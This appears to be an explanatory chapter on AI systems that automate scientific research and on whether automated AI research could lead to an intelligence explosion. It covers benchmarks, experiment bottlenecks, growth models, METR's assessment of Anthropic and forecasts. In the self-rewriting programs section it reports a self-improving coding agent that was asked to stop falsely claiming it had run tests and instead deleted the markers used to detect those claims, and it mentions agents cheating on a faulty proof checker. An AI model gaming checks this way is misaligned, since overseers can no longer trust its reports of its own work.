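A research assistant does one stage of the research cycle. AlphaFold, for example, predicts a protein's shape and leaves the rest to people. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, a Google DeepMind paper by Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2026), uses "AI scientist" for an agent that forms hypotheses, plans experiments and carries out the whole workflow with minimal human supervision. (Bengio's similarly named Scientist AI only estimates probabilities.) Most existing systems are somewhere between an assistant and an AI scientist, and people nearly always choose the question.

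### AlphaEvolve

Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve automates the middle of the cycle for problems whose solutions are computer programs. *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov and colleagues, 2025) explains how it works. The user supplies a working program, marks the parts that may change, and writes a scoring function that measures how good a program is. The system then repeats four steps:

1. It picks some earlier programs from a database and puts them in a prompt, along with their scores.
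2. A language model proposes a change to the code.
3. The scoring function runs the new program. Quick tests come first, so bad programs use little computing time.
4. The database keeps the best programs, plus some that work differently, so that the search doesn't get stuck on variations of one idea.

The system can still make progress when nearly all of the language model's attempts are wrong, because the scoring function discards the failures and each success becomes a starting point for the next attempt.

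AlphaEvolve's best-known result is a way to multiply two 4×4 tables of complex numbers using 48 multiplications. The school method takes 64, and a method from 1969 takes 49. The saving grows with larger tables, because the method can be applied repeatedly to blocks within them. For tables with about a million rows, it is applied at ten levels and uses 19% fewer multiplications than the 1969 method. The team also tried AlphaEvolve on more than 50 open problems in mathematics. It matched the best known solution on about 75% of them and beat it on about 20%.

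These results are superhuman in a narrow sense, since experts had worked on many of the problems for years. But the method needs a score that a computer can calculate quickly and that reflects what the user wants. A biologist who wants to know why a tumour resists a drug can't define such a score.

### Google's AI co-scientist

Google's AI co-scientist uses a tournament instead of a score to choose among hypotheses. *Towards an AI co-scientist* (Gottweis and colleagues, 2025) describes how a scientist states a research goal in ordinary language and several agents built on the Gemini 2.0 model work on it. Some agents propose hypotheses, drawing on published papers, and others review them for correctness, novelty and testability. A ranking agent compares hypotheses two at a time and picks a winner from each pair, with longer debates for the strongest candidates. Further agents improve or combine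 the leading hypotheses, enter the new versions in the tournament, and pass recurring criticisms back to the other agents.

The tournament uses Elo ratings, as chess does. If hypotheses A and B have ratings $R_A$ and $R_B$, the expected chance that A wins is

$$E_A=\frac{1}{1+10^{(R_B-R_A)/400}}$$

After each match, A's rating changes by $K(S-E_A)$, where $S$ is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, and $K$ scales the change. If A has a rating of 1,400, B has 1,200 and $K$ is 32, A is expected to win 76% of the time ($E_A = 0.76$). A win therefore raises A's rating by only 8 points, while a loss lowers it by 24. This means a few lucky wins against weak opponents raise a hypothesis's rating only slightly.

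The ratings measure how convincing a hypothesis is to a language model, not whether it is true. Gottweis and colleagues tested how well the ratings track the truth using difficult science questions with known answers, and the system's top-rated answer was right 78.4% of the time. That's encouraging, but a new hypothesis has no known answer to check it against. The same model also proposes and judges the hypotheses, so it is likely to have the same blind spots in both roles.

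Laboratory tests are better evidence. The system suggested existing drugs that might work against a type of leukaemia, and some of them slowed the growth of leukaemia cells in a dish, though many drugs that do this fail in patients. In another test, the system took two days to reach an explanation of how certain pieces of DNA spread between species of bacteria. A team at Imperial College London had spent years reaching the same explanation and hadn't yet published it. However, New Scientist later reported that the system had been given a 2023 paper by the team that contained an important part of the answer.

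### The AI Scientist

The AI Scientist, a system from the Japanese company Sakana AI and its academic partners, comes up with a research idea, searches the literature to see whether the idea is new, writes and runs the code for the experiments, plots the results, and writes a full paper. It doesn't need a laboratory because it studies machine learning, where an experiment is a program.

*The AI Scientist-v2* (Yamada and colleagues, 2025) reports that the team submitted three AI-generated papers, with the organizers' permission, to a workshop at ICLR, a leading machine learning conference. The human reviewers knew that some of the 43 submissions might be AI-generated, but not which ones. One paper received scores of 6, 7 and 6, enough for acceptance, and the team withdrew it as planned.

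This was a fair test with a modest result. Sakana says that workshops like this typically accept 60% to 70% of papers, so one acceptance out of three is below average, even though people chose which three to submit. The team thought none of the papers was good enough for the main conference. Peer review also verifies results much less reliably than a proof checker does, because reviewers rarely rerun the experiments.

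### The search that found a CRISPR-like system

In September 2026 Anthropic published a discovery in biology that it credited largely to AI. Its agents searched DNA for unfamiliar systems built around reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. They identified 3,500 candidates and narrowed them to 20, according to The Express Tribune's *Anthropic says Claude discovered novel enzyme system* (2026). One such enzyme, found in viruses that infect bacteria, sat next to an array of repeated DNA. Constantin's *Claude found a CRISPR-like enzyme system, and its job is still unknown* (2026) reports that an agent spotted the repeats "by eye". Similar repeats were the first sign of CRISPR, the bacterial defence system that scientists turned into a tool for editing genes.

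Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) says that Claude needed "only high-level direction from our scientists". Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic's Wet Lab and the Disputed Claude Enzyme Claim* (2026) quotes the technical report, which gives people a larger part:

| Stage | Who did it |
|---|---|
| Choosing what to look for | People, who wrote the initial prompt |
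| Searching the DNA and writing reports | Agents, in 949 sessions over 21.5 hours, without human intervention |
| Analysing the find further | People directed the work, and Claude wrote and ran the code |
| Laboratory work | People |

In one day, the agents read or wrote 215.6 million tokens, or about 227,000 per session. This work covered only part of the research cycle.

Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a biologist at the University of Copenhagen, says his team made the discovery first. The team found the enzymes in 2022 and nicknamed them "jumbotrons". It had known about the repeats for more than a year but hadn't published. The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) says the team had been sharing its research with Claude. Mestre worries that Anthropic used this information to train later models. Anthropic replied that it didn't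 train Claude on users' conversations and that its biologists can't see them. Hunt (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* that Mestre doesn't allege deliberate copying and thinks it more likely that people guided the search more than Anthropic suggested.

Nobody outside Anthropic can settle this from the published evidence. Anthropic could test the worry about training data by repeating the search with a model it trained before Mestre's team began sharing its work. If the older model also noticed the repeats, the team's conversations weren't needed to find them. This test would not show how much the initial prompt revealed.

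Other biologists question how much the agents discovered. *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarizes an article in MIT Technology Review, cites a widely shared post arguing that finding an odd cluster of genes is often the easy part, and that the real discovery is working out what it does. Anthropic doesn't know what its gene cluster does and hasn't shown that the enzyme is active. The history of CRISPR supports the objection. Japanese researchers noticed its repeats in 1987, but no experiment showed that they help bacteria resist viruses until 2007, and nobody turned the system into a programmable tool for cutting DNA until 2012. Using AI to shorten the first step from months to a day would leave most of that 25-year process unchanged.

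### Tests of laboratory skill

AI can already do some of the laboratory work too. SciUniverse, a benchmark from the company C5R, gives models control of a mostly automated laboratory. Its 92 tasks include working out a molecule's structure from measurements, making a fluorescent protein without living cells and pressing a ceramic powder into pellets. Clark reports that Claude Fable 5.1 did best, passing 45.3% of the tasks at a cost of about $41 per task. OpenAI's Astra model came second with 32.5%.

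The two models rank in the opposite order on Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench-Science*, which tests computer-based research tasks taken from scientists' own work. GPT-6 Astra scores 68.1% and Fable 5.1 scores 40%, so the laboratory scores don't simply reflect how good the models are at science on a computer. When the test came out, the best score was 30.0%, according to Terminal-Bench. GPT-6 Astra more than doubled it soon afterwards, so the laboratory scores could also become outdated quickly.

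SciUniverse mostly tests whether a model can carry out and adapt laboratory work. *TwinLab-Bench* (Wan and Zhu, 2026) requires models to design the experiments themselves. A second AI agent simulates the laboratory, using calculators built from a real laboratory's records to work out what each experiment would have shown. The tested model then writes a report, which the benchmark compares with a hidden answer from the same records. The best model, Claude Fable 5.2, averaged 45.0 over 52 tasks.

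### What an AI scientist has to assume

An AI that ran the entire cycle would depend on three assumptions, one of which is that it can find good questions by searching. A search needs some way to tell that a question is good before anyone has answered it, and the obvious measures work badly. For instance, an agent that looked for surprising data might spend its time studying errors from faulty instruments. In the cases above, people chose the problem or at least the field. Anthropic's agents picked 20 candidates out of 3,500, which shows that AI can filter within a subject that people have already judged worthwhile.

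Another assumption is that the system can check its results. AlphaEvolve can do this with a scoring function, but a tournament judge or a peer reviewer can make mistakes that a scoring function can't.

The third is that experiments are cheap, or that a computer can simulate them. *When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce* (2026) considers a future in which AI does almost all scientific work that needs only a computer better and more cheaply than people do. Mathematics could then advance far faster, but other sciences would still have to wait for physical evidence.

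### Waiting for experiments

Suppose a project spends 60% of its time on thinking and 40% waiting for experiments. If AI makes the thinking $s$ times as fast and cuts the waiting by a factor of $k$, the project goes faster by a factor of

$$\frac{1}{0.6/s+0.4/k}$$

Under Amdahl's law, experiments limit how much faster a research project can go, because adding thinkers doesn't speed them up. If experiments take 40% of the original project time and thinking takes the other 60%, thinking ten times as fast makes the project 2.2 times as fast, and unlimited thinking speed makes it only 2.5 times as fast.

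That matters for superintelligence because Genewein and colleagues' standard requires a system to do ten years of expert work in one year. If four of those ten years were spent waiting, even a system that thought instantly would have to cut the waiting to a quarter. A system that thought ten times as fast as people would have to cut it to a tenth.

The 40% figure is only an illustration. It would be close to zero for a proof and could be much higher for a new medicine. Tomašev and colleagues cite "Eroom's law" ("Moore" spelled backwards), the observation that the inflation-adjusted cost of developing an approved drug has doubled roughly every nine years, despite better drug-design software. One estimate puts that cost at $2.6 billion. Clinical trials are a major reason, and each new drug also has to be compared with a growing number of existing ones. Genewein and colleagues estimate that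 the computing cost of a fixed AI task falls at least fourfold a year. At that rate, computing would become about 260,000 times cheaper in the nine years it takes the cost of a drug to double.

AI could make some clinical trials slower by finding treatments that suit fewer patients. Suppose 20,000 patients a year are willing to join trials for a disease. A trial open to all of them could recruit 400 in about a week, but a trial of a better treatment that suits only 1% of them would take two years to recruit the same number. Tomašev and colleagues expect AI to help with finding and keeping volunteers, but doubt that this will remove the problem.

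Existing data can replace only some experiments, since records alone often can't show what caused what. Simulations let a researcher change one thing and see what happens, and they work well as filters. Suppose 10 out of 1,000 candidate materials are good, and a simulation passes 90% of the good ones and 10% of the rest. The laboratory then has to test only 108 materials to find nine of the good ones. Simulations are riskier when an agent searches for the highest-scoring candidates, since some will score well only because the simulation is wrong about them. Tomašev and colleagues therefore want simulations to be used to narrow down the candidates, and physical experiments to make the final choice.

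### Choosing better experiments

The best reply to the argument that experiments are a bottleneck is that a smarter scientist needs fewer of them. Protein design already provides some evidence for this. In Anthropic's *How Claude is accelerating protein design and analytical chemistry* (2026), Claude designed small proteins meant to stick to 15 targets and succeeded for 14 of them. Between 22% and 35% of its designs worked, compared with the 10% to 15% that Anthropic describes as typical. If each design succeeds or fails independently, a laboratory would need 7 to 13 of Claude's designs, or 19 to 29 typical ones, for a 95% chance of at least one success.

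However, this saves more money than time, because a laboratory can test 29 designs at the same time. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude designed working protein binders* reports that two outside firms made and tested the proteins, which still takes weeks.

The speed of research depends on the number of rounds, meaning how often the scientist has to wait for results before planning the next experiments. *Autonomous Science Bench* (2026) tests agents on this kind of planning, usually by replaying measurements scientists have already made. In one task, the agent looks for strong magnetic materials. Of 604 candidates, 20 are good enough to count, and the agent may test 64 in four rounds of 16. Choosing 64 at random would find about two of the 20. If each round took two weeks, the search would take eight weeks, whereas testing the same 64 materials one at a time would take almost two and a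 half years. An AI that needed only two rounds would finish in four weeks.

An AI researcher would need to predict experimental results well, and current models are only moderately good at this. In *Science Prediction Universe*, Tu, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked agents to predict the outcomes of experiments in chemistry, materials science, biology and medicine. They scored the answers by rank correlation, which is 1 if the agent puts the outcomes in exactly the right order and 0 if its order is unrelated to the real one. The best set-up scored 0.478 and the worst 0.227.

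Even a moderate correlation is useful. Suppose a laboratory can test only the tenth of its candidates that an agent ranks highest. If predictions and results both follow a bell curve, 32% of the tested candidates would truly belong in the top tenth with the best agent, 19% with the worst, and 10% with random selection. The best agent would therefore find the same number of top candidates with about a third as many tests as random selection. This roughly threefold reduction is a bit less than the fourfold cut in waiting that the ten-year project requires, and it shortens the wait only if the tests would have run one after another.

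Adding more agents may not improve the predictions much. Tu and colleagues found that the agents agreed with each other far more than with the real results. The agents had little trouble using their tools, but they relied on the same simple assumption that an outcome keeps rising or falling as some quantity increases. Many real outcomes don't. For example, an enzyme's activity rises with temperature only until the heat destroys the enzyme.

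### A market for experiments

When ideas take little effort to produce but experiments still require substantial resources, someone has to decide which ideas to test. Tomašev and colleagues propose an economy for science, in which AI agents and human researchers negotiate and trade for money, laboratory time and data. Agents would have to weigh the expected benefit of testing a hypothesis against the resources required, and compare that test with the alternatives. Everyone who contributed would receive credit and payment, including those who supplied failed results, because a recorded failure can keep other laboratories from repeating it.

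Suppose a laboratory has ten free weeks. One project would take all ten and has a 50% chance of a result worth $8 million, so its expected value is $4 million. Five shorter projects would take two weeks each, and each has a 10% chance of a result worth $10 million. Their combined expected value is $5 million, so the laboratory should run those instead. A committee could work this out for six proposals, but not for the millions that a large population of agents might send every day. Tomašev and colleagues think that grant committees and peer review may be too slow to handle that many.

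The calculation is only as good as the probabilities that go into it. An agent that competes for laboratory time has a reason to exaggerate its chances. Making it pay from a limited budget or lose reputation after bad forecasts would discourage this. But honest agents can still be wrong, and if they share the same errors, they would bid up the same bad experiments. A market also tends to neglect basic research, whose benefits go mostly to people who didn't pay for it. Tomašev and colleagues recognize this and want institutions designed so that such research still gets funded.

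Better allocation could make good use of existing laboratories, but it can't shorten a five-year trial. Tomašev and colleagues therefore also call for investment in laboratory robots and better simulators, and expect progress to be very uneven, with the fastest gains in fields where a computer can check the answer.

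## Whether automated AI research leads to superintelligence

AI research is one of the fields where a computer can check many of the answers, because an experiment is usually a training run that ends with a score. A good result can also improve the AI that does the research, which can then help build even better AI. This loop is called recursive self-improvement. If each improvement came faster than the one before, AI might go from human level to superintelligence within a few years, a scenario known as an intelligence explosion.

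### Good's argument

The British mathematician I. J. Good made the original argument in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). It has four premises, though Good left the last one unstated:

1. People will build an ultraintelligent machine, one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. A machine that surpasses every person at design can build better machines than people can.
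4. Each new machine can improve on itself by enough to keep the process going.

Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion.

Premise 1 assumes a machine that would already be close to superintelligence, which is more than the argument needs. An AI that was excellent at AI research but mediocre at law could start the loop, so modern versions of the argument begin with AI that can do the work of an AI company's researchers.

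Premise 2 is true but leaves out experiments. Researchers rarely know beforehand which change to a model will help, so they train small models to find out. Even a brilliant designer would need computing power to run these experiments.

Premise 3 compares the machine with one person, but large teams design today's models. A single machine slightly better than the best researcher wouldn't outdo a whole company, but a company that can run one copy can usually run thousands, so the premise probably holds.

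Most of the argument depends on premise 4. If the first machine designs one that is 10% better, and each later machine achieves half the previous percentage gain, the gains are 10%, 5%, 2.5% and so on, and no machine is ever more than about 21% better than the first. If each machine instead improves on the last by 10%, fifty rounds produce one 117 times as good as the first. Good gave no reason to expect one pattern rather than the other.

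### Programs that rewrite themselves

In 2003 the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber designed a program that changes itself only after proving that the change is useful. This "Gödel machine" starts with an ordinary method for its task, a utility function, and a description of its own code and hardware in formal logic. While the ordinary method works on the task, another part of the program searches for a proof that a rewrite would bring more expected utility than leaving the code alone and searching further. If it finds one, the machine makes the change. It can rewrite any part of itself, including the part that searches for proofs.

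But very few useful changes have such a proof. Nobody has proved that one neural network design will learn English better than another, so researchers train both and compare them. It is also hard for the machine to justify a successor that relies on the same rules as it does. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a consistent system of rules that can express arithmetic can't prove its own consistency.

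The Darwin Gödel Machine, which Jenny Zhang, Jeff Clune and colleagues published in 2025, uses tests instead of proofs. It is a coding agent that edits its own code much as AlphaEvolve edits other programs. It keeps an archive of earlier versions and is more likely to build on those that score well on programming problems. After 80 rounds, the agent's success rate on SWE-bench, a test made from real software bugs, had risen from 20% to 50%. Its changes included better tools for editing files and a procedure for writing several solutions and picking one.

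Tests make self-improvement practical, but an agent can cheat on them, as other agents did with the faulty proof checker. Zhang and colleagues asked one version of their agent to stop falsely reporting that it had run tests. It got a perfect score by removing the markers they used to detect the false reports.

The language model inside the agent also stayed the same, so only the surrounding software improved. Improving the model too would require training a new one to test each change, which takes far more computing power than editing a file.

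Genewein and colleagues distinguish three routes by which AI could improve AI: better designs, better data and better cooperation. A better design might be a new kind of network or training method. To get better data, developers can have a model think for a long time about hard problems, then train the next model on its correct solutions. Genewein and colleagues think something like this is already happening. Better cooperation means organizing a group of agents more efficiently, as Cursor did with the swarms that rebuilt SQLite. A change to how agents cooperate can take effect the same day, whereas a new design takes effect only with the next training run.

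### A model of the feedback loop

Whether such a loop speeds up or dies out depends on two opposing effects, and a standard model of innovation from economics can represent both. Let $A$ be software efficiency, meaning how much AI work a company gets out of fixed hardware. With research effort $R$, software efficiency grows at the rate

$$\frac{1}{A}\frac{dA}{dt}=c\,R^{\lambda}A^{-\beta}$$

where $c$ is a constant. The exponent $\lambda$ is the parallel-returns exponent, which Ord puts between about 0.5 and 0.7 for swarms. The exponent $\beta$ measures how fast ideas get harder to find.

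If AI does all the research and the hardware stays fixed, doubling $A$ doubles the number of AI researchers the company can run. $R$ is then proportional to $A$, and the growth rate is proportional to $A^{\lambda-\beta}$. Each doubling of $A$ multiplies the growth rate by $2^{\lambda}$ because it adds researchers, but also divides it by $2^{\beta}$ because it uses up easy ideas.

Progress therefore accelerates if $r=\lambda/\beta$ is greater than 1. This ratio, called the returns to software research, is the number of times efficiency doubles each time cumulative research effort doubles. Suppose $\lambda$ is 0.6 and the first doubling takes three months.

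| $r$ | Length of each doubling, compared with the last | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 76% | 12 months |
| 1.2 | 93% | 22 months |
| 1 | 100% | 30 months |
| 0.7 | 120% | 76 months |

At $r=0.7$, ten doublings of software efficiency, or about a thousandfold gain, would take more than six years. That is about as long as they would take at the threefold yearly gain that Genewein and colleagues estimate for recent algorithms. So automation would speed up progress at first, but the speedup would fade.

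Taken literally, the model gives infinitely many doublings in less than four years at $r=1.2$, which is absurd. Solomonoff, who invented the universal predictor, described this kind of growth for AI in 1985. In finite systems, such growth eventually meets obstacles and flattens into an S-shaped curve. Genewein and colleagues say nobody knows when this would happen to automated AI research.

If $\beta$ is 0.5, raising $\lambda$ from 0.5 to 0.7 raises $r$ from 1 to 1.4. Clark reports that Ord had hoped $\lambda$ would turn out lower for AI agents, because the measured value makes an intelligence explosion more likely.

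### Estimates of r

Researchers estimate $r$ by comparing past gains in efficiency with past growth in research effort. Epoch AI estimated it at about 0.8 for the chess program Stockfish and about 1.4 for computer vision. In 2025 Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden, of the research organization Forethought, used a range from 0.4 to 3.6 for AI software, with a central guess of 1.2. Within that range, progress could either fizzle out quickly or accelerate into a very fast intelligence explosion.

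The data measure research effort crudely, by counting staff or authors. The computing power available for experiments also grew along with the number of researchers, so their effects are hard to separate. For example, if efficiency doubled 1.2 times each time both doubled, and computing power accounted for half of that, researchers alone would give an $r$ of only 0.6. The loop would then slow down on fixed hardware.

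Some improvements also save much more computation on large models than on small ones. Part of the historical progress may therefore have depended on ever larger training runs, which fixed hardware wouldn't allow. Finally, $r$ can fall over time as software approaches whatever limits it has, so even a correct estimate for the past decade might be too high for the next.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

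The best public evidence on whether the loop has begun comes from inside Anthropic. METR staff, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people, worked there from August 12 to October 29, 2026. They interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

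Their main measure was Anthropic's version of an Epoch AI index that combines many benchmarks into one score. Anthropic's scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they had between March 2024 and October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, but thought other causes had probably contributed in late 2025.

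The result surprised people who had thought carefully about the question. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

Outsiders can't check most of the reasoning. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

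The public part is sensitive to the method. Other reasonable analyses give speed-ups from 1.1 to 2.9 times, and including models from all developers gives 1.4. METR offers two explanations for the lower all-developer figure. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make its recent progress look faster than it was, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other companies do.

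A single large improvement could also look like a change of pace. In *dprkay's Shortform*, the pseudonymous dprkay (2026) redrew METR's graph and found that the data fit quite well with a jump when Anthropic introduced its larger Mythos models, followed by progress 1.63 times as fast as before. The distinction matters because only a faster pace keeps adding gains over time.

Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers. METR's finding may therefore be weak evidence of progress on work that is harder to score.

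### What a doubled pace implies

If AI really has doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up the researchers by far more than that, as Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Overall progress comes from both better software and more training compute, and the growth in training compute didn't speed up. If the two had contributed equally before, software progress would have to triple for overall progress to double. If software had contributed twice as much as compute, software progress would have to be 2.5 times as fast.

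Software progress depends on both researchers and computing power for experiments. If these matter equally and only the researchers' work speeds up, tripling the pace of progress takes nine times as much work. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so Cotra roughly estimates that researchers would need to work ten times as fast.

Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about twelvefold. That fits surprisingly well, but people are poor judges of how much AI helps them. In a 2025 METR trial, experienced programmers thought AI had made them 20% faster when it had made them 19% slower.

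Even a tenfold speed-up wouldn't show that $r$ is above 1. Adding a large amount of AI labour raises the pace whatever $r$ is, and $r$ determines whether the pace then keeps rising. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, therefore divides the loop into three links and asks what METR's findings imply for each:

| Link | Davidson's revised view |
|---|---|
| Better AI supplies more research labour | Much stronger than he thought |
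| More labour adds to total research effort | Slightly stronger, but a shortage of computing power could still limit it |
| More effort produces better AI | A bit stronger |

Someone who doubts that AI caused the acceleration should make a bigger change to the last of these estimates, because if the extra progress didn't come from extra effort, each unit of effort must have produced more than before. Davidson concludes that the evidence favours accelerating progress but that "it could still go either way".

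### Evidence from OpenAI

According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), its agents completed an estimated 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that the agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, the process of running a finished model.

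The overall rate covers only the tasks that researchers chose to give agents. The rise from 23% to 46% understates the agents' progress if researchers gave them harder tasks as they improved, and overstates it if researchers learned which tasks to keep for themselves.

Even if agents did 46% of all research work instantly and people did the rest at their usual speed, research would go only 1.9 times as fast. A tenfold speed-up would require people to do no more than a tenth of the original work. Agents can also do useful work that nobody would otherwise have had time for, so this isn't a strict limit, but OpenAI's figures are hard to reconcile with a tenfold speed-up there.

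*Grendel1209's Shortform* (2026) makes a related objection to METR's conclusion. OpenAI's models are not far behind Anthropic's, so OpenAI's researchers should also be much more productive. Their use of coding tools has risen about 900% since July, and they change much more code, but the number of experiments per researcher has almost levelled off.

However, a company whose computers are always busy can't run many more experiments, no matter how much faster its researchers work. The benefit of AI would then be better experiments. The flat number of experiments is therefore better evidence that computing power is scarce than that AI isn't helping.

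Other data from OpenAI suggest that its progress has sped up too. In November 2026, OpenAI published the log-loss of its base models on the company's own code. METR calculated that this loss has fallen about seven times as fast since early 2026 as it did from 2022 through 2025.

Standard scaling laws predict the opposite. If each tenfold increase in training compute removes 20% of the remaining avoidable loss, the first takes it from 1 to 0.8 and the next only from 0.8 to 0.64. So OpenAI probably did more than scale up at its old pace. But it's impossible to tell from the loss whether AI or people found the improvement, and a single very good idea could cause a steep fall that doesn't continue.

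### Computing power for experiments

The loop in the growth model assumes that extra AI researchers are useful even if the company has no extra computers for their experiments. Economists describe how well one input can replace another with the elasticity of substitution, $\sigma$. If labour $L$ and computing power $K$ are equally important, research effort is

$$E=\left(\tfrac12 L^{\rho}+\tfrac12 K^{\rho}\right)^{1/\rho},\qquad \sigma=\frac{1}{1-\rho}$$

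Suppose a company multiplies its research labour by 100 and keeps the same computers. With $\sigma=2$, its research effort rises about 30-fold. With $\sigma=1$, where the formula becomes $\sqrt{LK}$, it rises tenfold. With $\sigma=0.5$, it only doubles, and adding more labour can't raise it beyond that.

Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to measure $\sigma$ in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), using data from four leading AI companies for 2014 to 2024. Their result depended on what counts as an experiment. When they counted all the computing power used for research, labour could easily replace it. When they instead assumed that useful experiments have to be nearly as large as the best current models, and so require more computing power every year, labour and computing power were complements, meaning that more of one is worth little without more of the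 other. Four companies over ten years provide very little data for choosing between these assumptions.

Supporters of the loop reply that better researchers get more out of each experiment because they can choose more informative tests, stop hopeless runs early and write faster code. They can also experiment on small models and predict how the results will carry over to large ones, though this method fails if an idea helps only at large scale.

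METR's assessment also counts against the severe version of the bottleneck. In Cotra's calculation, Anthropic's software progress has sped up by a factor of 2.5 to 3 with no extra growth in training compute, which would be impossible in the example with $\sigma=0.5$. But Davidson notes that hiring or computing power for experiments may also have grown faster. The result also doesn't rule out milder bottlenecks that would stop the acceleration at several times today's pace.

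METR saw no evidence of a bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but Anthropic redacted its analysis of several specific bottlenecks. The hardware also won't stay fixed, and steady growth in computing power could keep overall progress fast even if $r$ is a little below 1.

### Ideas that get harder to find

The classic evidence that ideas get harder to find comes from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020) by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues. The number of transistors on a chip has doubled about every two years, but keeping up that pace in 2014 took 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s.

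The same figures imply a high $r$, although they seem to count against self-improvement. Over that period, chip density doubled about 21 times while the number of researchers doubled about four times, so each doubling of researchers went with about five doublings of density. If chips had done the research, and each doubling of density had doubled the number of researchers, progress would have accelerated dramatically. For the American economy as a whole, the estimates imply an $r$ of about 0.3, far too low for acceleration. AI software might resemble either chips or the whole economy, so the direct estimates of its $r$ matter.

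The philosopher David Thorstad argues in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024) that accelerating growth is an extraordinary claim for which nobody has given strong enough evidence. Thorstad argues that new ideas get harder to find, that slow steps hold up everything else, and that hardware has physical limits. Exponential increases in computing power, Thorstad adds, have often produced only steady improvement, for example in chess.

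This last objection applies even if $r$ is above 1. Software a thousand times as efficient need not be a thousand times as intelligent in any useful sense. But Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective computing power grows tenfold a year, which amounts to a thousandfold increase in three years. Over roughly the past three years, the time horizon of the best public models went from minutes to about a working week. Another change of that size in one or two years would be enormous, whether or not it was enough for superintelligence.

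Thorstad is right that nobody has shown that growth can accelerate for long, but superintelligence might not require that. It requires only enough doublings before progress slows, and nobody knows how many would be enough.

In September 2026, Naam estimated that the software loop was five to ten times too weak to sustain itself. One reason was that OpenAI had used 124 times as many tokens per researcher but run only 1.6 times as many experiments. If that relationship is a power law, doubling the tokens yields about 7% more experiments. Naam also cited Anthropic's statement that more powerful AI has been key to maintaining the current pace, so some of the benefit of better AI goes into maintaining progress rather than speeding it up.

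Naam calls the estimate tentative and says it should change with the data. The estimate predates METR's assessment, which is a good reason to raise it, though not necessarily by a factor of five. The number of experiments is also a doubtful measure of progress, because one well-chosen experiment can be as useful as a hundred poor ones. The same point applies to Grendel1209's objection.

### Forecasts

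METR's assessment led the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, to bring its forecasts forward sharply. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. At that point, a company would rather lose all its human researchers than its AI ones. Before the update, Daniel Kokotajlo, whose forecast was the earliest in the group, had put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029 at 50%.

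Lambert (2026), in *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence*, also expects AI to transform research. Lambert thinks models will be superhuman within a few years at the engineering needed to run large numbers of chips, that experiments will become much easier, and that good ideas will matter more than good programming. But Lambert doesn't expect this to make the models "dramatically different in nature". On this view, AI speeds up the routine parts of research, and people still have to supply the new ideas.

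The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel rejects that division. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and the best experts in every field by 2030. Earlier in 2026, Patel thought superintelligence was probably most of a decade away.

The main reason for the change was mathematics. Patel grants that AI is much better at solving well-defined problems than at asking deep questions or starting new fields. This weakness matters a lot in mathematics, where people want understanding as well as answers. But AI companies mainly want to know whether a new training recipe produces a better model, and they can use the recipe without understanding why it works.

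Patel's example is the transformer, the 2017 network design behind today's language models. The AI researcher Sholto Douglas thinks people could have invented it two years earlier, because researchers had already identified its central idea. A persistent system that connects scattered ideas might find many similar improvements.

Ege Erdil, an AI researcher formerly at Epoch AI, is more doubtful. In a debate on November 27, 2026, he gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. His median estimate for full automation was 2040. In *The Case for Multi-Decade AI Timelines* (2025), he argued that progress in AI comes mainly from growing computing power, and that researchers who can only think faster will soon run short of experiments and data.

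Patel and Erdil seem to disagree about premise 4 of Good's argument. Patel believes a large supply of excellent AI researchers would by itself compress years of progress into one. Erdil believes most of those years were spent accumulating computing power and data, which more researchers can't replace. In terms of the growth model, they disagree about $\sigma$ and therefore $r$.

The comparison with mathematics is weakest here, because Lean can check a proof in minutes, while checking an idea about training may take weeks on a large share of a company's computers, and an idea that works on a small model may fail on a large one. Patel's forecast also requires an extra step, from AI research to every other field, and in many of those fields progress has to wait for physical experiments.

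The next year should test their disagreement fairly well. If Anthropic's pace continues to rise while its computing power grows at the old rate, labour can replace more computing power than Erdil thinks. If agents take over most of the research and the pace stays at about twice the old pace, computing power is a real bottleneck.

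## Limits that all the designs share

More computing power helps every design, but on some problems even a huge increase helps very little. In an exhaustive search, as in Levin search, each extra yes-or-no choice doubles the work. A machine ten times as fast can therefore handle only about 3.3 more choices ($\log_2 10$) in the same time, and one a thousand times as fast only about ten more.
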